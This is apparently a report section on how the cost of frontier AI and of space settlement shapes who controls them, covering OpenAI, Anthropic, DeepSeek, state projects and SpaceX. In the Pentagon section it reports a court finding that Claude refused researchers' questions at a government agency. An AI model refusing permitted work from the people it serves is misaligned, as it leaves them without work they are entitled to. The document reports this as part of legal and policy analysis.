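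### Would the large firms have built it anyway?

Google, Microsoft and Facebook might have produced similar systems without any of these founders. Google started its own deep-learning group in 2011, and in June 2012, before AlexNet's win, the group reported training a network on 16,000 processor cores. In *Wired* (2013), a University of Washington post about Google's purchase of DNNresearch, the computer scientist Ed Lazowska recalled a Microsoft demonstration of instant English-to-Chinese voice recognition. In February 2014, Fortune's *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* described big AI efforts at Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook as well. Google researchers also invented the transformer, the network design that OpenAI adopted in 2018 for its first GPT language model.

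This is strong evidence that the method would have advanced, but weaker evidence that the firms would have aimed at general intelligence as early. The analysts Fortune quoted expected AI to improve existing products and protect Google's lead. According to the LessWrong review, Google's founders understood AI's future better than Sundar Pichai, who later ran the company, but were not active enough to offset his nearer-term focus. As with the disk-drive makers, having money and engineers did not guarantee that a firm would put them to their most disruptive use.

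The outsiders also influenced what the large firms did. Musk may have prompted Google to buy DeepMind by boasting to Page about his investment in it, according to the same review. Google then paid for research that DeepMind's founders had chosen. Without the outsiders, large firms would probably still have built powerful language and image systems, perhaps some years later, and described them as better search engines and assistants. Those firms would have been less likely to make room for safety research, because its advocates in 2010 had few allies in the industry.

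## Advanced AI since 2019: who decides when development costs billions

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but held back the full version in case people misused it. By August two recent graduates of Brown University had trained their own copy with about $50,000 of free cloud computing. No student could do that with the leading models of 2026. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Only large companies, financial markets and states can supply money on this scale. Founders still run some of the leading laboratories, so this period can help show whether the people who pay for an expensive technology also decide what happens to it.

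### What the leading models cost

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 3.1. At that rate, the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Besides the final run, companies also pay for experiments and researchers. For models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, put hardware at 47–67% of the development cost, research staff at 29–49% and energy at 2–6%.

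Growth may have sped up since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the computing used in training is growing fivefold a year and the cost 3.5-fold. Cost is growing more slowly mostly because chips are improving, with a dollar buying about 49% more performance each year.

The cost of the most expensive runs, where it is known, has grown more slowly. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts its rise from under $1 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. A tenfold rise in a little over three years is about a doubling each year. Secrecy may explain part of the difference. In mid-2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 calculations. Elon Musk's company xAI had released that model a year earlier. There are informal guesses but no independent published estimates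 of the training compute for the closed models that led the field in 2026.

Spending on data centres is better documented. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The table compares their full-year spending plans with Anthropic's spending and the cost of the atomic bomb.

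| Spending | Amount per year | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, 2023 | $433 million | under 0.002% |
| The same, at the rate of July–September 2026 | about $40 billion | 0.13% |
| Atomic bomb, average of 1943–1945 | about $600 million | 0.3% |
| Capital spending of the four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.4% |

As a share of economic output, the four companies are spending about as much in one year as the whole Apollo programme cost. However, not all of this spending is for development. Much of the new equipment will run finished products for customers, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. Anthropic's figure also includes the cost of serving its users.

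Even these companies now need outside money. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that they and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) describes investors losing patience. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day in October after it kept its spending plans despite slowing advertising growth. Shareholders and lenders could slow AI development in this way without making any decision about the technology itself. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied Anthropic's plans and judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, although the largest laboratories plan to build far more than their profits could pay for.

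### OpenAI looks for a patron

When OpenAI's founders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars, they agreed to set up a for-profit company but quarrelled over who would control it. According to the account OpenAI published with their emails, Musk, its largest individual donor, wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. He withheld funds during the talks, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected that Musk's terms could give one man absolute control of artificial general intelligence, which they had founded OpenAI to prevent. Musk then proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. The others refused, and he left. Musk disputes OpenAI's account and has sued it for abandoning its charitable purpose, but the emails do show that he tried to use his funding to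 gain control and failed.

In March 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, created a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and had a duty to put its mission ahead of investors' profits. That July, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing.

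Microsoft got no board seat and did not set the research goals, which remained the founders'. It did limit OpenAI's choice of supplier, and it gained a privileged position in selling products based on the models. Microsoft therefore had less control over OpenAI in 2019 than the German army had over its rocket engineers, who had to work on army premises to develop a weapon for the army. One reason is that OpenAI already aimed to build more capable models, which Microsoft wanted to sell.

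### The board dismisses Altman

By November 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote on its board. On 17 November four directors of the nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They told Microsoft only shortly before announcing the dismissal. On paper, the directors had the independence from investors that the 2019 structure was meant to give them.

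The OpenAI board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman lasted five days. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

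High costs made Microsoft's offer much more powerful. Staff who left to form a new company would have needed billions of dollars of computing to continue their work, and few organisations besides Microsoft could provide it quickly. But Microsoft could not have reversed Altman's dismissal alone. If most of the staff had accepted it, Microsoft would have gained only one executive by hiring him. Although neither the employees nor Microsoft had a vote, together they made the board's formal power unusable.

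### The conversion of 2025

Later investors attached explicit conditions. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank led a planned investment of $40 billion, which could have been cut in half if the change did not happen by the end of the year. OpenAI's proposed new structure would have ended the nonprofit's control. After objections from former staff and others, and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

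In October 2025 OpenAI's for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

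In this case the patrons limited the founders and also obtained ordinary shares with no cap on profits. The cap had been one of the first choices about who would own the benefits of general intelligence. State officials then limited the patrons by insisting that the nonprofit keep its authority. It is uncertain how much that authority matters, because almost the same people sit on both boards and the directors in 2023 had similar authority.

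### Anthropic's investors and their votes

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, and soon needed money on a similar scale. Some of their first backers shared their worries. Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million investment in 2021, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder also funded work on AI risk, invested about $500 million in 2022. FTX collapsed within months, and its bankruptcy managers sold the shares. Amazon and Google then became the most important investors.

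Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public share sale, states that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. The trustees have no financial stake. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while most of the company's business partners hold non-voting shares. Amazon and Google each owned more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the sale price of $83 a share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

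These rules protect the founders from investors better than they protect the trust from the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This is a realistic possibility, since employees were decisive at OpenAI in 2023. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The people who set Anthropic's course in 2021 therefore remain in control, even though they have taken far more money from investors than the Wright brothers did, who had sold most of their company within six years of their first flight.

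Anthropic's contracts may restrict it more than its shareholders do. The Tech Portal reports about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue was $67.8 billion. It also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale, so it could afford to pause for some months. Pausing for several years would be much harder, because it would still owe these payments while competitors took its customers. Its suppliers also have an interest in growth. Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, which all make chips or rent out computing, bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public sale.

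On the day of the listing in November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as more qualified, with Anthropic admitting outside evaluators on its own but slowing down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The founders have the votes to keep Amodei's promise, but nobody outside the company can easily enforce it.

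### Universities lose the largest experiments

Rising costs reduced the role of universities more than that of new companies. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Industry also attracted people who might have built these models elsewhere. About 21% of new American PhDs in AI went into industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020.

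*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, reports that purely academic teams became scarcer in research that needs a lot of computing, especially work on large general-purpose models. Academics turned to studying and adapting models that companies had already trained and released. Besiroglu and colleagues worry that this leaves fewer independent people able to scrutinise the technology. The change coincided with rising costs, but higher salaries in industry would have drawn researchers away in any case.

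*$100K or 100 Days* (2024), by Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues, surveyed 50 academic researchers and found that only about 10% had access to Nvidia's H100, then one of the most powerful chips in wide use. Leading companies were buying H100s by the tens of thousands. The paper also showed that a small language model could be reproduced on four chips in 18 days, where the original developers had used 64 chips for three days.

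Universities can still influence how companies build models, because some ideas need little computing to test. In 2023, a Stanford group published a simpler way to train a model from people's preferences, and several companies adopted it. But researchers who invent a method have no say over the products that use it. If their laboratory cannot afford large training runs, a company that can will choose the data, safeguards and release date.

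### DeepSeek and the price of catching up

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step about as well as OpenAI's best public system of a few months earlier. The company had said that the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, cost about $5.6 million, so spending billions seemed unnecessary. Investors were alarmed, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day.

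DeepSeek calculated its $5.6 million figure by multiplying 2.79 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That left out salaries, earlier research, failed experiments and the price of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek's hardware had cost well over $500 million. Amodei wrote in an essay on the release that DeepSeek's results matched those of American models seven to ten months older, and that one of Anthropic's own leading models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He runs a competitor and wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down the achievement. Still, the fair comparison is between $5.6 million and a few tens of millions, a much smaller gap than the headlines suggested.

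DeepSeek is also an example of an outsider entering an expensive field. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made his money running a hedge fund and said he wanted to build general intelligence. The fund had bought thousands of chips before the United States restricted their sale to China, so Liang needed no outside backer at first. Few people could have done the same, but he came from neither the state nor a large technology firm.

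Later developers can reach an existing level of performance for much less than the first one paid. They already know that level is possible, can read published methods and can train their systems on other models' answers. Competition and greater efficiency also reduce the price of using a model. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied greatly by task.

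Some companies, including DeepSeek, publish the finished weights of their models, so anyone can download a working system without training it. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best of these "open-weight" models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on an index that combines many tests. The gap was larger in computer security. In October Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in that field, six to seven months behind.

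These figures cover copying and later use, which are not part of development cost. They still matter for control because the first developer's safeguards may not last long. A company can refuse dangerous requests to its closed model and suspend users who persist. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that anyone can run and modify an open-weight model, and that its provider cannot change copies people already have.

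### Could many people build it before anyone builds it safely?

In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Asya Bergal (2020) considered a worrying extreme of this process, in which a very large number of people could build dangerous general AI before anybody could build a safe version. She thought this was most likely if safe systems were much harder to build than unsafe ones, progress depended more on software than on computing power, individuals' computing power grew quickly, and organisations could not keep their software secret for long.

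So far, progress at the frontier has depended heavily on computing. The cost of keeping up rises 3.5-fold a year, the opposite of what Bergal's scenario requires. Matching an old frontier, however, gets cheaper over time. Suppose a group can spend $50,000, a ten-thousandth of the cost of a $500 million training run. If chips improved by 49% a year and methods stayed the same, the group would have to wait about 23 years to afford the same run. But methods also improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. If both trends continued, the group's money would go 4.2 times further each year, and the wait would be a little over six years.

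Individuals are therefore unlikely to build their own version of a new model for several years, which would give the leading laboratories time to find safeguards or defences. But if one company publishes its model, the wait can shrink to a few months, as in the unilateralist's curse. Few companies can publish such a model, because near-frontier models are still expensive to develop. A government could ask each of them to stop, which it could not do with thousands of hobbyists.

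Bergal's condition about secrecy seems at least partly true. Researchers change employers, companies publish some of their methods, and competitors learn from a public model's answers. Nobody knows whether safe general AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI. Bergal also mentioned a related scenario in which somebody builds a safe system first, but it cannot protect people against unsafe ones that appear soon afterwards. The evidence fits that scenario better, because few organisations can lead the field, but in less than a year many people can use what those organisations have made.

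### When would a state start its own project?

Governments have so far left general AI to companies. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas asked when this might change. They argued that a crash programme helps only once researchers understand a problem well enough to have a clear plan. Before then, much of the extra money goes to exploring dead ends. Afterwards, it could greatly shorten development, as it did with the atomic bomb once physicists knew roughly how much uranium they needed. If a government came to believe that AI had reached this point, it might quickly lose interest in openness and international cooperation.

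The companies' spending suggests that they think they have such a plan, at least in outline. No state is publicly known to have started a comparable effort to build general AI. Officials may be less convinced, or they may see private companies as already carrying out the crash programme with private money. If the second explanation is right, high cost helps to keep the state out, since a takeover could require public money to replace what investors now provide.

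In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a takeover by the American government. He expected it to bring the leading researchers into a secure project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that companies could not protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and that private executives should not command a technology that could decide wars. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

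Critics reply that AI is more like electricity than a bomb. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, but buy them from private industry and keep only the final military uses secret. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also warns that a rush for an American monopoly would alarm China, which might sabotage the project before it succeeded.

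The comparison with electricity is imperfect because training a leading model takes many advanced chips. Few companies make them, so a government can restrict them much as it restricts fissile material. The United States has limited chip sales to China since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that a large data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses chips from the Chinese company Huawei has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. A state can therefore influence who develops the most advanced models without owning a laboratory. It could also build or rent a lot of computing capacity itself, because the leading laboratories do not hold it all. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

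Other proposals would have several states share a project. Some people want a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory funded by its member governments. Others take Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, as their model. Its members invested jointly and had votes based on their shares, of which the United States initially held 61%. That arrangement reassured the country that had the technology, but a government already ahead in AI has less reason to offer others a share.

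### Shares in place of a national project

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies develop AGI and sell shares to private investors, pension funds and governments around the world, even rival ones. The host government would regulate safety but promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom mainly argues that existing property law may be more reliable than a new institution for AI. Powerful people who owned shares would also have a personal reason to defend the arrangement, and countries that might otherwise race to build AGI could buy shares in the leading company.

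Bostrom compares fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people. If they shared a national project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He puts the figure for worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal. The calculation treats ownership as if it always brought influence. It also counts a poor American's voice in a national project only as an equal share, although voters can remove a government and small shareholders can rarely remove a board.

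Bostrom notes that the present system already resembles his model, and Anthropic's listing is a partial test of it. Anybody with a brokerage account can now share in Anthropic's profits, but all the public shareholders together cannot outvote the founders. Bostrom allows for different classes of share, including some that give founders many votes, though he would ideally spread both votes and profits widely. Anthropic's founders would say that concentrated votes protect its mission, which may be true, but this also means that foreign governments gain little influence by investing.

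### Rules in Europe and a promise in Washington

The European Union regulates AI companies without owning them. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times that many. These developers have to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect their models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

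A company with $60 billion in annual revenue could therefore face a fine of $1.8 billion. Losing access to the European market would probably do more harm. Officials can use these powers to veto some of a developer's choices after it has made them, but not to choose what it works on. The EU also ties its rules to the amount of computing, which treats expense as a sign of importance. A cheaper model that reaches the same ability with better methods could escape the automatic presumption.

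The United States relied on a voluntary White House accord that no court can enforce. President Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, the companies would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety. The government had much stronger powers and was already using one of them against a company that signed.

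### Anthropic and the Pentagon

TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic insisted on keeping some contractual limits on their use. In March 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military supply chain under two laws, which allowed his department to stop contractors from using its products.

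Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the first was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the military remained free to choose another supplier but could not use the disagreement to cut the company off from unrelated business. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second decision by two votes to one. It applied a broader law, which the majority read as not requiring hostile intent by the supplier.

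The appeals court's reasons concerned the model's design. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the government showed that Anthropic's model, Claude, had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also objected that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The court thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the court also thought that the way Anthropic had trained the model could constrain the military even if the company could not change the model after delivery. A developer's early choice about safeguards can therefore be treated as a security risk.

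The ruling gives other laboratories a reason to accept the government's terms. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could use the same law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with military needs. But the government acted as a very powerful customer, and did not take over Anthropic or order it to retrain its models. Anthropic could do without the government's business because it had many other customers. The Wrights, with one type of plane and no other buyer in prospect, would have been in a much weaker position in 1908.

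Anthropic contested the appeals court's decision. Federal contractors that relied on its models still faced legal risk in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Investors nonetheless agreed on 18 November to pay $81.3 billion for Anthropic's shares, in the largest initial public offering on record.

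## Space settlement: private founders in a field states once paid for

A space settlement is a place beyond Earth where people live permanently. Nobody has built one. Governments paid for every journey to the Moon in the 1960s and 1970s, spending even more than the atomic bomb had cost, but left no base there. The best-known attempts at settlement now come from two private founders, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Jeff Bezos of Blue Origin. Neither had worked in the space industry before starting his company, and both want huge numbers of people to live away from Earth, a goal no government had adopted. If either man directs the first settlements, someone from outside the industry will have steered a technology that may cost more than any other so far.

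### What settlement would cost

Reaching orbit is the cheapest step and the one with the best-known price. In 2018 Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, calculated that the space shuttle had carried cargo to low Earth orbit for about $54,500 a kilogram, while SpaceX was advertising its Falcon 9 rocket at about $2,700. The Falcon 9 figure assumes a full load, which few customers have, and it is the price of using a finished rocket. For a settlement, however, launch prices are part of the development cost, because somebody has to send up everything the settlers need before the settlement can function.

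Landing people on another world costs far more. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed returning to the Moon and then going to Mars, and NASA spent 90 days preparing a plan. *The Return of the Space Visionaries* (Simberg, 2018) reports that NASA's managers each described their own programmes as indispensable, and that cost estimates reached $400 billion. That was about 7% of a year's American output, or roughly $2 trillion at the same share today. NASA would have spread the spending over decades, but it never carried out the plan.

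The engineer Robert Zubrin thought most of this expense was unnecessary. In his plan, Mars Direct, an uncrewed return ship would leave first, carrying about six tonnes of hydrogen. On Mars, a small chemical plant would combine the hydrogen with carbon dioxide from the air to make more than 100 tonnes of methane and oxygen, enough fuel for the journey home. A crew would set out in a second ship about two years later, once the tanks were full. Making the fuel on Mars greatly reduces the weight that has to leave Earth, which is expensive to launch because of the rocket equation.

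Zubrin estimated that a Mars expedition would cost $20 billion to $30 billion. NASA's estimators later put an enlarged version of the plan at about $55 billion, or about $240 billion today, which is close to the cost of the atomic bomb. Nobody has tested either figure. Bainbridge accepted that using Martian materials might save a lot, but thought the expedition could still cost more than people would pay.

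Estimates of what it would cost to keep a settlement going are little more than guesses. In 2019 Musk, the leading advocate of a self-sustaining city on Mars, estimated that it would cost between $100 billion and $10 trillion, a hundredfold range. For a rough comparison, NASA spends about $3 billion a year on the International Space Station, which usually has seven people aboard. That is more than $400 million a year per resident, before counting what other countries pay. If a Mars settlement could support people for 1% of that, a thousand residents would cost about $4 billion a year. A million would cost more than $4 trillion, about a seventh of American output, unless they produced most of what they needed.

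Advocates of space settlement often base their cost targets on what a settler could afford. In 1978 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that the cost had to fall to about $40,000 a person, which Simberg converts to $150,000 in 2018 dollars. Musk has aimed for a fare of $200,000, about the price of an American house. Moving a million people at that fare would cost $200 billion, not counting the cost of building the city they would live in.

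### The O'Neill movement

In 1969 Gerard O'Neill, a physics professor at Princeton, asked his students whether a planet was the best place for a growing industrial civilisation, and together they concluded that it was not. In his 1977 book *The High Frontier*, O'Neill proposed rotating habitats, built from lunar material, that would each house thousands of people. The rotation would replace gravity by pressing people against the outer wall. The residents would pay their way by building solar power stations in space and beaming the energy to Earth as microwaves.

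His supporters founded the L-5 Society in 1975, naming it after a point where a habitat could keep a stable position relative to the Earth and the Moon. They hoped to be living there by 1995. NASA hosted a summer study of the idea, but Senator William Proxmire promised "not a penny for this nutty fantasy". Private investors were no keener, because the power stations would have been extremely expensive and there were cheaper ways to make electricity on Earth.

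The society had more success opposing a treaty, the 1979 Moon Agreement. Its members feared that the agreement would prevent private settlement because it called the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind. Michaud (1986) connects their passionate opposition with the hope, common among space enthusiasts at the time, of living beyond the reach of governments. The society hired a lobbyist, which a few thousand enthusiasts could afford even though they didn't have the money to build a single habitat. The United States never joined the agreement, but other groups also opposed it, so the society's share of the credit is uncertain.

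The movement's ideas also reached people who later became rich. As a Princeton student in the 1980s, Bezos took O'Neill's courses and led the local branch of a student space society. *Guiding Visions of the Space Age* (Goodman, 2019) traces SpaceX's and Blue Origin's long-term goals to more than a century of astronomy, journalism and science fiction about Mars and the future. Keeping such ideas in circulation took little money, so they could last for decades before a rich supporter took them up.

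### Two founders and their first customers

Bezos started Blue Origin in 2000 and paid for it from his Amazon fortune, selling about $1 billion of shares a year by 2017. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 and put in about $100 million, most of what he had made from selling the payments company PayPal. The same share of national output today would be roughly $250 million, about three times what Goddard received from all his private donors.

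SpaceX's first rocket, the small Falcon 1, failed three times between 2006 and 2008 before reaching orbit on 28 September 2008. NASA had already agreed, in August 2006, to pay SpaceX up to $278 million towards a larger rocket and a cargo capsule. In December 2008, with the company close to bankruptcy, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract for 12 cargo flights to the space station.

By 2012 SpaceX had spent about $1 billion. Musk had supplied roughly a tenth, other investors another tenth, and customers most of the rest. NASA paid $400 million to $500 million, at least four times as much as Musk. His fortune paid for the risky start, while the American government paid for most of the scale-up. That government had refused to finance the Wrights until they could show a working machine, but it backed SpaceX after the company's first failure.

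NASA paid SpaceX fixed amounts as the company reached agreed milestones, and SpaceX had to cover any overrun, unlike under the cost-plus contracts that Arrow described. SpaceX kept its designs and could sell the same rocket to other customers. NASA wanted cheap deliveries and had no particular need to own the vehicle.

Blue Origin had a more patient backer and moved more slowly. Its New Glenn rocket first reached orbit in January 2025, 24 years after the company began. SpaceX had reached orbit in six years, though with a much smaller rocket. Two companies are too few to prove much, but the comparison suggests that customers with deadlines can help a company as well as restrict it.

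### NASA's estimate for Falcon 9

In 2011 NASA compared SpaceX's spending on Falcon 9 with the prediction of NASA's own cost model, which uses the weight and complexity of a rocket's parts and records of earlier projects. The predicted cost was nearly $4 billion if NASA had developed Falcon 9 in its traditional way, and about $1.7 billion with a more commercial approach. SpaceX had spent about $300 million on Falcon 9, plus $90 million on Falcon 1, according to figures that NASA checked.

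The difference is large but easy to exaggerate. Falcon 9 used an engine that SpaceX had developed for Falcon 1, and its engineers could draw on half a century of publicly funded research. When NASA's staff entered better information from SpaceX, the model's commercial estimate fell to about $440 million. The $300 million also covers only the first version of the rocket, and Musk later said that making the lower stage reusable had cost about $1 billion more.

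Even so, the comparison shows that the cost of developing a technology depends partly on who develops it. SpaceX made many parts itself, had fewer layers of contractors and accepted failures that would have embarrassed a public agency. If outsiders can develop a technology several times more cheaply than established institutions, a forecast based on those institutions' past costs will underestimate how many parties can enter the field.

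### Outsider control or a new supplier?

Starship, the rocket Musk wants to use for Mars, is the best evidence that he directs SpaceX's technology. He presented the first version in 2016, when no government had asked for it. NASA chose Starship as a lunar lander in 2021, for $2.9 billion, after prototypes had flown. The agency was fitting its programme to a vehicle that SpaceX had designed for its own purposes, a freedom the German Army had not given its rocket engineers.

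NASA, however, makes most of the important decisions about the Moon landings. It picks the astronauts, the destination and the date, and its own rocket and capsule will carry the crews from Earth. It also requires each company to land without a crew first, and it must certify the landers. NASA wanted a second supplier from the start so that it would not depend on one company, but Congress delayed the money until 2023, when Blue Origin won a contract worth $3.4 billion, according to Next Wave Wire's *With NASA Tweaking Its Artemis III Timeline, Blue Origin Lands Its Shot* (2026).

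NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, has promised to supervise suppliers closely, saying that when one misses a deadline, NASA staff "will be knocking on the door" to help solve the problem (KSL's *The most complicated launch campaign ever* (2026)). CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* reports that in October 2026 a programme manager told reporters NASA would wait as long as possible before deciding which company's lander would carry the first crew.

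SpaceX and the government depend on each other. In June 2025, during a public quarrel, President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the Dragon capsule, which NASA relied on to take crews to the space station. Neither carried out his threat. According to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*, federal customers provide about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue. That would be about $3.7 billion of its $18.7 billion in revenue in 2025. SpaceX could now survive without federal money, though it could not have in 2008.

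The customer may still have changed the order of Musk's plans. In February 2026 he said he would build a city on the Moon first and leave Mars for later (El Español's *China un poco más cerca de la Luna* (2026)). In *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (2026), Matija Renčelj of the European Space Policy Institute said the change reflected Washington's priorities and the need to reassure investors. Joseph Gonzalez, an engineer who worked on NASA's lunar programme, disagreed. He thinks SpaceX still intends to reach Mars and sees the Moon as a place to find problems first because it is only days away.

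### A rocket company that mostly invests in AI

In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, which already owned the social network X. The purchase made AI the company's largest area of capital spending. Of the combined business's $20.7 billion in capital spending in 2025, $12.7 billion went to AI, $4.2 billion to the satellite internet service Starlink and $3.8 billion to rockets and other space work, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*. Starlink was profitable, but the company as a whole lost $4.9 billion.

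SpaceX sold shares to the public that June. The company told investors in its prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that Musk would hold about 82% of the votes and could decide who sat on the board. He owned only about 42% of the equity before the sale, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026), but his special shares carry ten votes each. Unlike Anthropic's seven founders, who have to share their decisive vote, Musk can use his alone.

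The sale did not produce a large fund for settlement. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had committed more than three-quarters of the proceeds to repaying debts and buying radio spectrum, leaving less than $18 billion, which it wanted for AI. Customers are also giving SpaceX reason to invest in AI. Anthropic has agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing, or $15 billion a year, about four times what the US government paid the company in 2025. SpaceX has also warned investors that it may prioritise its plan for data centres in orbit over new government work.

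Musk has a personal incentive to build a settlement. In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted him a billion extra shares, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be worth $600 billion or more. He gets none of them unless at least a million people live permanently on Mars, and the full award also requires SpaceX to reach a market value of $7.5 trillion. However, the award does little to commit him to settlement. He controls the board that made it, and his existing shares, worth about $700 billion at the expected listing price, do not depend on Mars. He can spend on settlement without being outvoted, and nobody can force him to do so.

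### The race back to the Moon

Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, 18 years to the day after Falcon 1, and released a new generation of Starlink satellites. A second orbital flight on 13 November carried another 26 satellites. SpaceX had hoped to catch both parts of the rocket at the launch site, but the booster came down in the sea (Exame's *SpaceX lança Starship em missão com previsão de 14 voltas* (2026)).

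SpaceX still has to show that one Starship can refuel another. The ship uses almost all its fuel to reach orbit, so it cannot continue to the Moon or Mars without more. SpaceX plans to have a series of tankers fill a depot in orbit, which will then fill the lander. The methane and oxygen have to stay extremely cold, or they boil away. In a 2024 test, SpaceX moved oxygen only between two tanks inside a single ship.

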